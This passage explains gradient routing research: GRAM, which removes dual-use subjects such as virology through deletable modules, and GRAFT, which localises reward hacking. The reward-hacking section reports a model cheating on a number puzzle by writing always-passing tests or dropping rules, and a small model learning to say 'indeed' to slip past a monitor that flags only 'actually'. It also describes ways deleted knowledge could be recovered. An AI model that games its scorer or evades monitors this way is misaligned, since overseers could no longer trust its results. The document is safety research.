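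GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each restricted subject, such as virology. Each layer outputs the sum of its main MLP, called the core, and any modules that are switched on. On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together, and the module always learns. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training is meant to remove virology from the model.

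Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which training freezes the general parameters whenever the model learns from restricted text. In practice, Roland and colleagues let restricted text update the general parameters some of the time (half the time in their main test), because this improves performance when the module is switched on. The model without its modules has therefore been trained directly on virology papers, and only measurements support the claim that it resembles a model that was never trained on them.

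Their measure, the compute ratio, compares the tested model's loss on a subject with an ordinary model's loss over the course of training. If the ordinary model had the same loss 60% of the way through training, the compute ratio is 0.6. The ideal is at least 1 for subjects the developers want to keep and 0 for those they want to remove.

Even a filtered model usually has a ratio well above 0, because much of what an ordinary model learns about any subject is general language. In a small experiment with children's stories on 48 topics, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 on a topic excluded from its training data. GRAM had a ratio of 0.61 on the same topic with that topic's module deleted. On the general stories, GRAM had a ratio of 0.94 and the filtered model had 0.96.

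The main test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on separately filtered data, one with none of these subjects and four with one each. GRAM performed similarly to these models on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed, using a fifth of the computation.

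A simpler method did the same. It trains a model only on general text, then adds a small set of adjustable parameters, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. If the labels are accurate, this gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM because the underlying model never learns from the restricted text. GRAM did better when modules for several subjects were active together. Its virology performance stayed the same with all four modules active, while combining the adapters reduced performance on every subject.

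GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Absorption would explain this result, because GRAM leaves every module active on unlabelled text and lets all the parameters learn. However, they haven't tested that explanation directly, and they removed the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as virology written in informal language, and a module trained on the documents it catches may absorb less from the ones it misses. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research.

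Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the restricted text at 1% of the general text. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that larger models get more of their improvement on a subject from knowledge specific to it, which general text can't supply. Although this ratio fell, they caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's result for the retained subject at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the trend.

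Roland and colleagues tested whether the knowledge could be recovered by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages about a removed subject, or about 0.5 million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. A method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible lost most of its effect. So the test can expose knowledge that is hidden rather than removed, but it uses very little fine-tuning, equal to about two steps of the Wikipedia test, where relearning took 350 steps. They describe it as a model of a limited adversary and expect that with more fine-tuning, even filtered models would partly recover the knowledge.

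The budget also stayed the same as the models and their training data grew. Larger models would probably have recovered less of what an ordinary model knows even if their resistance hadn't improved, so the test's setup partly explains the finding that resistance increases with scale.

### Knowledge that a model works out again

In the forum discussion of GRAM, a reader asked whether it would still be useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The toy model shows how continual learning could undo the deletion. Routing removes the training pressure to store the concept elsewhere only while the module is present. Deleting f brings back the error of 1 − r, and if the model continues to train on anything that requires the concept, gradient descent will reduce that error by increasing r.

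The reply argues that filtering and GRAM would still help even if a model could derive dangerous instructions from a large amount of virology in its prompt. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor the prompts and intervene. The model would also have to process perhaps millions of tokens first, so removing the knowledge at least makes misuse more expensive.

This is a reasonable defence of GRAM as one safeguard among several, but it doesn't cover a model whose parameters keep changing as it learns, or a model that people run on their own computers, where nobody can monitor the prompts. Shilov and colleagues expect their models, like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered ones, to remain vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing facts.

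Roland and colleagues also concede that closely connected subjects, such as virology and general biology, may be impossible to separate cleanly, whether by filtering or by GRAM. Anthropic considers this the deeper open problem. It hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude model.

### Cheating that a monitor misses

Routing can also target a kind of behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring program has flaws, the model may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can add a monitor that lowers the score when it detects cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

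In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor to choose which parameters to update, without changing the score. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons, the forget adapter and the retain adapter, to a trained model whose own parameters stay fixed. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Other attempts update both adapters. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

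One test of GRAFT used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once, and write one program containing its solution and another to test that solution. It got full marks if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

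With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule about using each number once in about 26% of its attempts. Developers who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty gave similar results. Under GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while it still had the forget adapter. After the researchers deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. In a version of the task where the model couldn't cheat, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

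Deleting an adapter doesn't by itself stop the model from cheating. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. Preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model performed worse on the puzzle. In both GRAFT and preventative steering, another component supplies the unwanted behaviour during training, but GRAFT's component keeps learning along with the rest of the model.

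In the puzzle experiment, the undetected kinds of cheating didn't emerge during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbed them. Replacing the test already earned full marks and carried no penalty, so the model had no reason to look for another method. Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six simple environments, and in some of them it kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and got extra marks for using words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed", so a penalty taught the model to say "indeed" constantly. In these environments, deleting the forget adapter suppressed the undetected cheating as well.

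Absorption is one possible reason. Another is that the forget adapter had already made undetected cheating likely, in which case attempts containing such cheating would produce only small updates to any parameters. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory runs, they didn't find the clear difference in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't indicate how often penalties fail in practice.

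Like preventative steering, GRAFT removes a disposition and leaves the concept in place. Qwen3-8B's original parameters, which GRAFT never changes, still contain whatever the model knew about tests and how to defeat them. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included cheating so that it would discover cheating more reliably, and it then cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

### What else the deletion removes

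Deleting parameters also removes anything useful they have learned. In the 0.7-billion-parameter model, deleting the virology neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 for biology text. The removal became selective only after fine-tuning.

The toy model shows how this happens. Suppose that ordinary text also requires an output of 1 and updates both r and f. Each rises to ½, so deleting f halves the output. Developers can prevent this by training on some examples with f switched off. The loss on those examples is ½(1 − r)², which is zero only when r is 1, and the loss on the other examples then pushes f back to 0. Ward and colleagues call this anchor training. Selective gradient masking does it with the retain data that the model processes without its forget parameters, and GRAM does it with the general text that the core processes alone.

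Anchor training matters more for some tasks than for others. For the number puzzle, the anchor was a set of ordinary programming problems in which cheating was impossible, and leaving it out made no significant difference. In two of the six simple environments, leaving out the anchor reduced performance on the intended task to near zero, and in a third it reduced performance below that of the untrained model.

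Anchor examples should contain little of the unwanted concept, because any that contain it train the retained parameters on it, with no forget parameters to absorb it. Developers therefore still need some reliable labels, but only for the text they use as anchors, whereas a filter needs a correct decision about every document. In the Wikipedia experiment, the anchors were 10% of the articles not labelled as biology.

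Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, encountered the same problem with a method that doesn't mask gradients at all. They trained small autoencoders to compress colours into four or five numbers and tried to reserve the first number for red. To do this, they added a term to the loss that pulled labelled reds towards a fixed direction,

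1 − z·v,

where z is the code, scaled to length 1, and v is the direction (1, 0, 0, …). About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to place red there. They then deleted red by setting to zero all the weights that write or read the first number.

In the first version, the deletion destroyed cyan along with red. The average squared error rose from zero to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, while lime, purple and grey were unaffected. Cyan is the opposite of red when computers mix colours, so the network had probably placed it at the other end of the same axis. The labels had drawn red to the reserved number but hadn't kept other colours away from it.

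In a second version, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that pushed every colour away from the reserved number, while only the labelled reds were pulled back towards it. Deleting that number then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan intact. A decoder that answered with a random colour would have an average error of 1/3 on red, so this one had apparently lost all information about red. These results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs.

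This error measures how well the existing decoder works without the deleted number, which it had learned to use for red. A new decoder trained on the remaining four numbers might still recover some information about red. In the digit experiment, Cloud and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a new decoder on the half of the code that was supposed to lack the digits.
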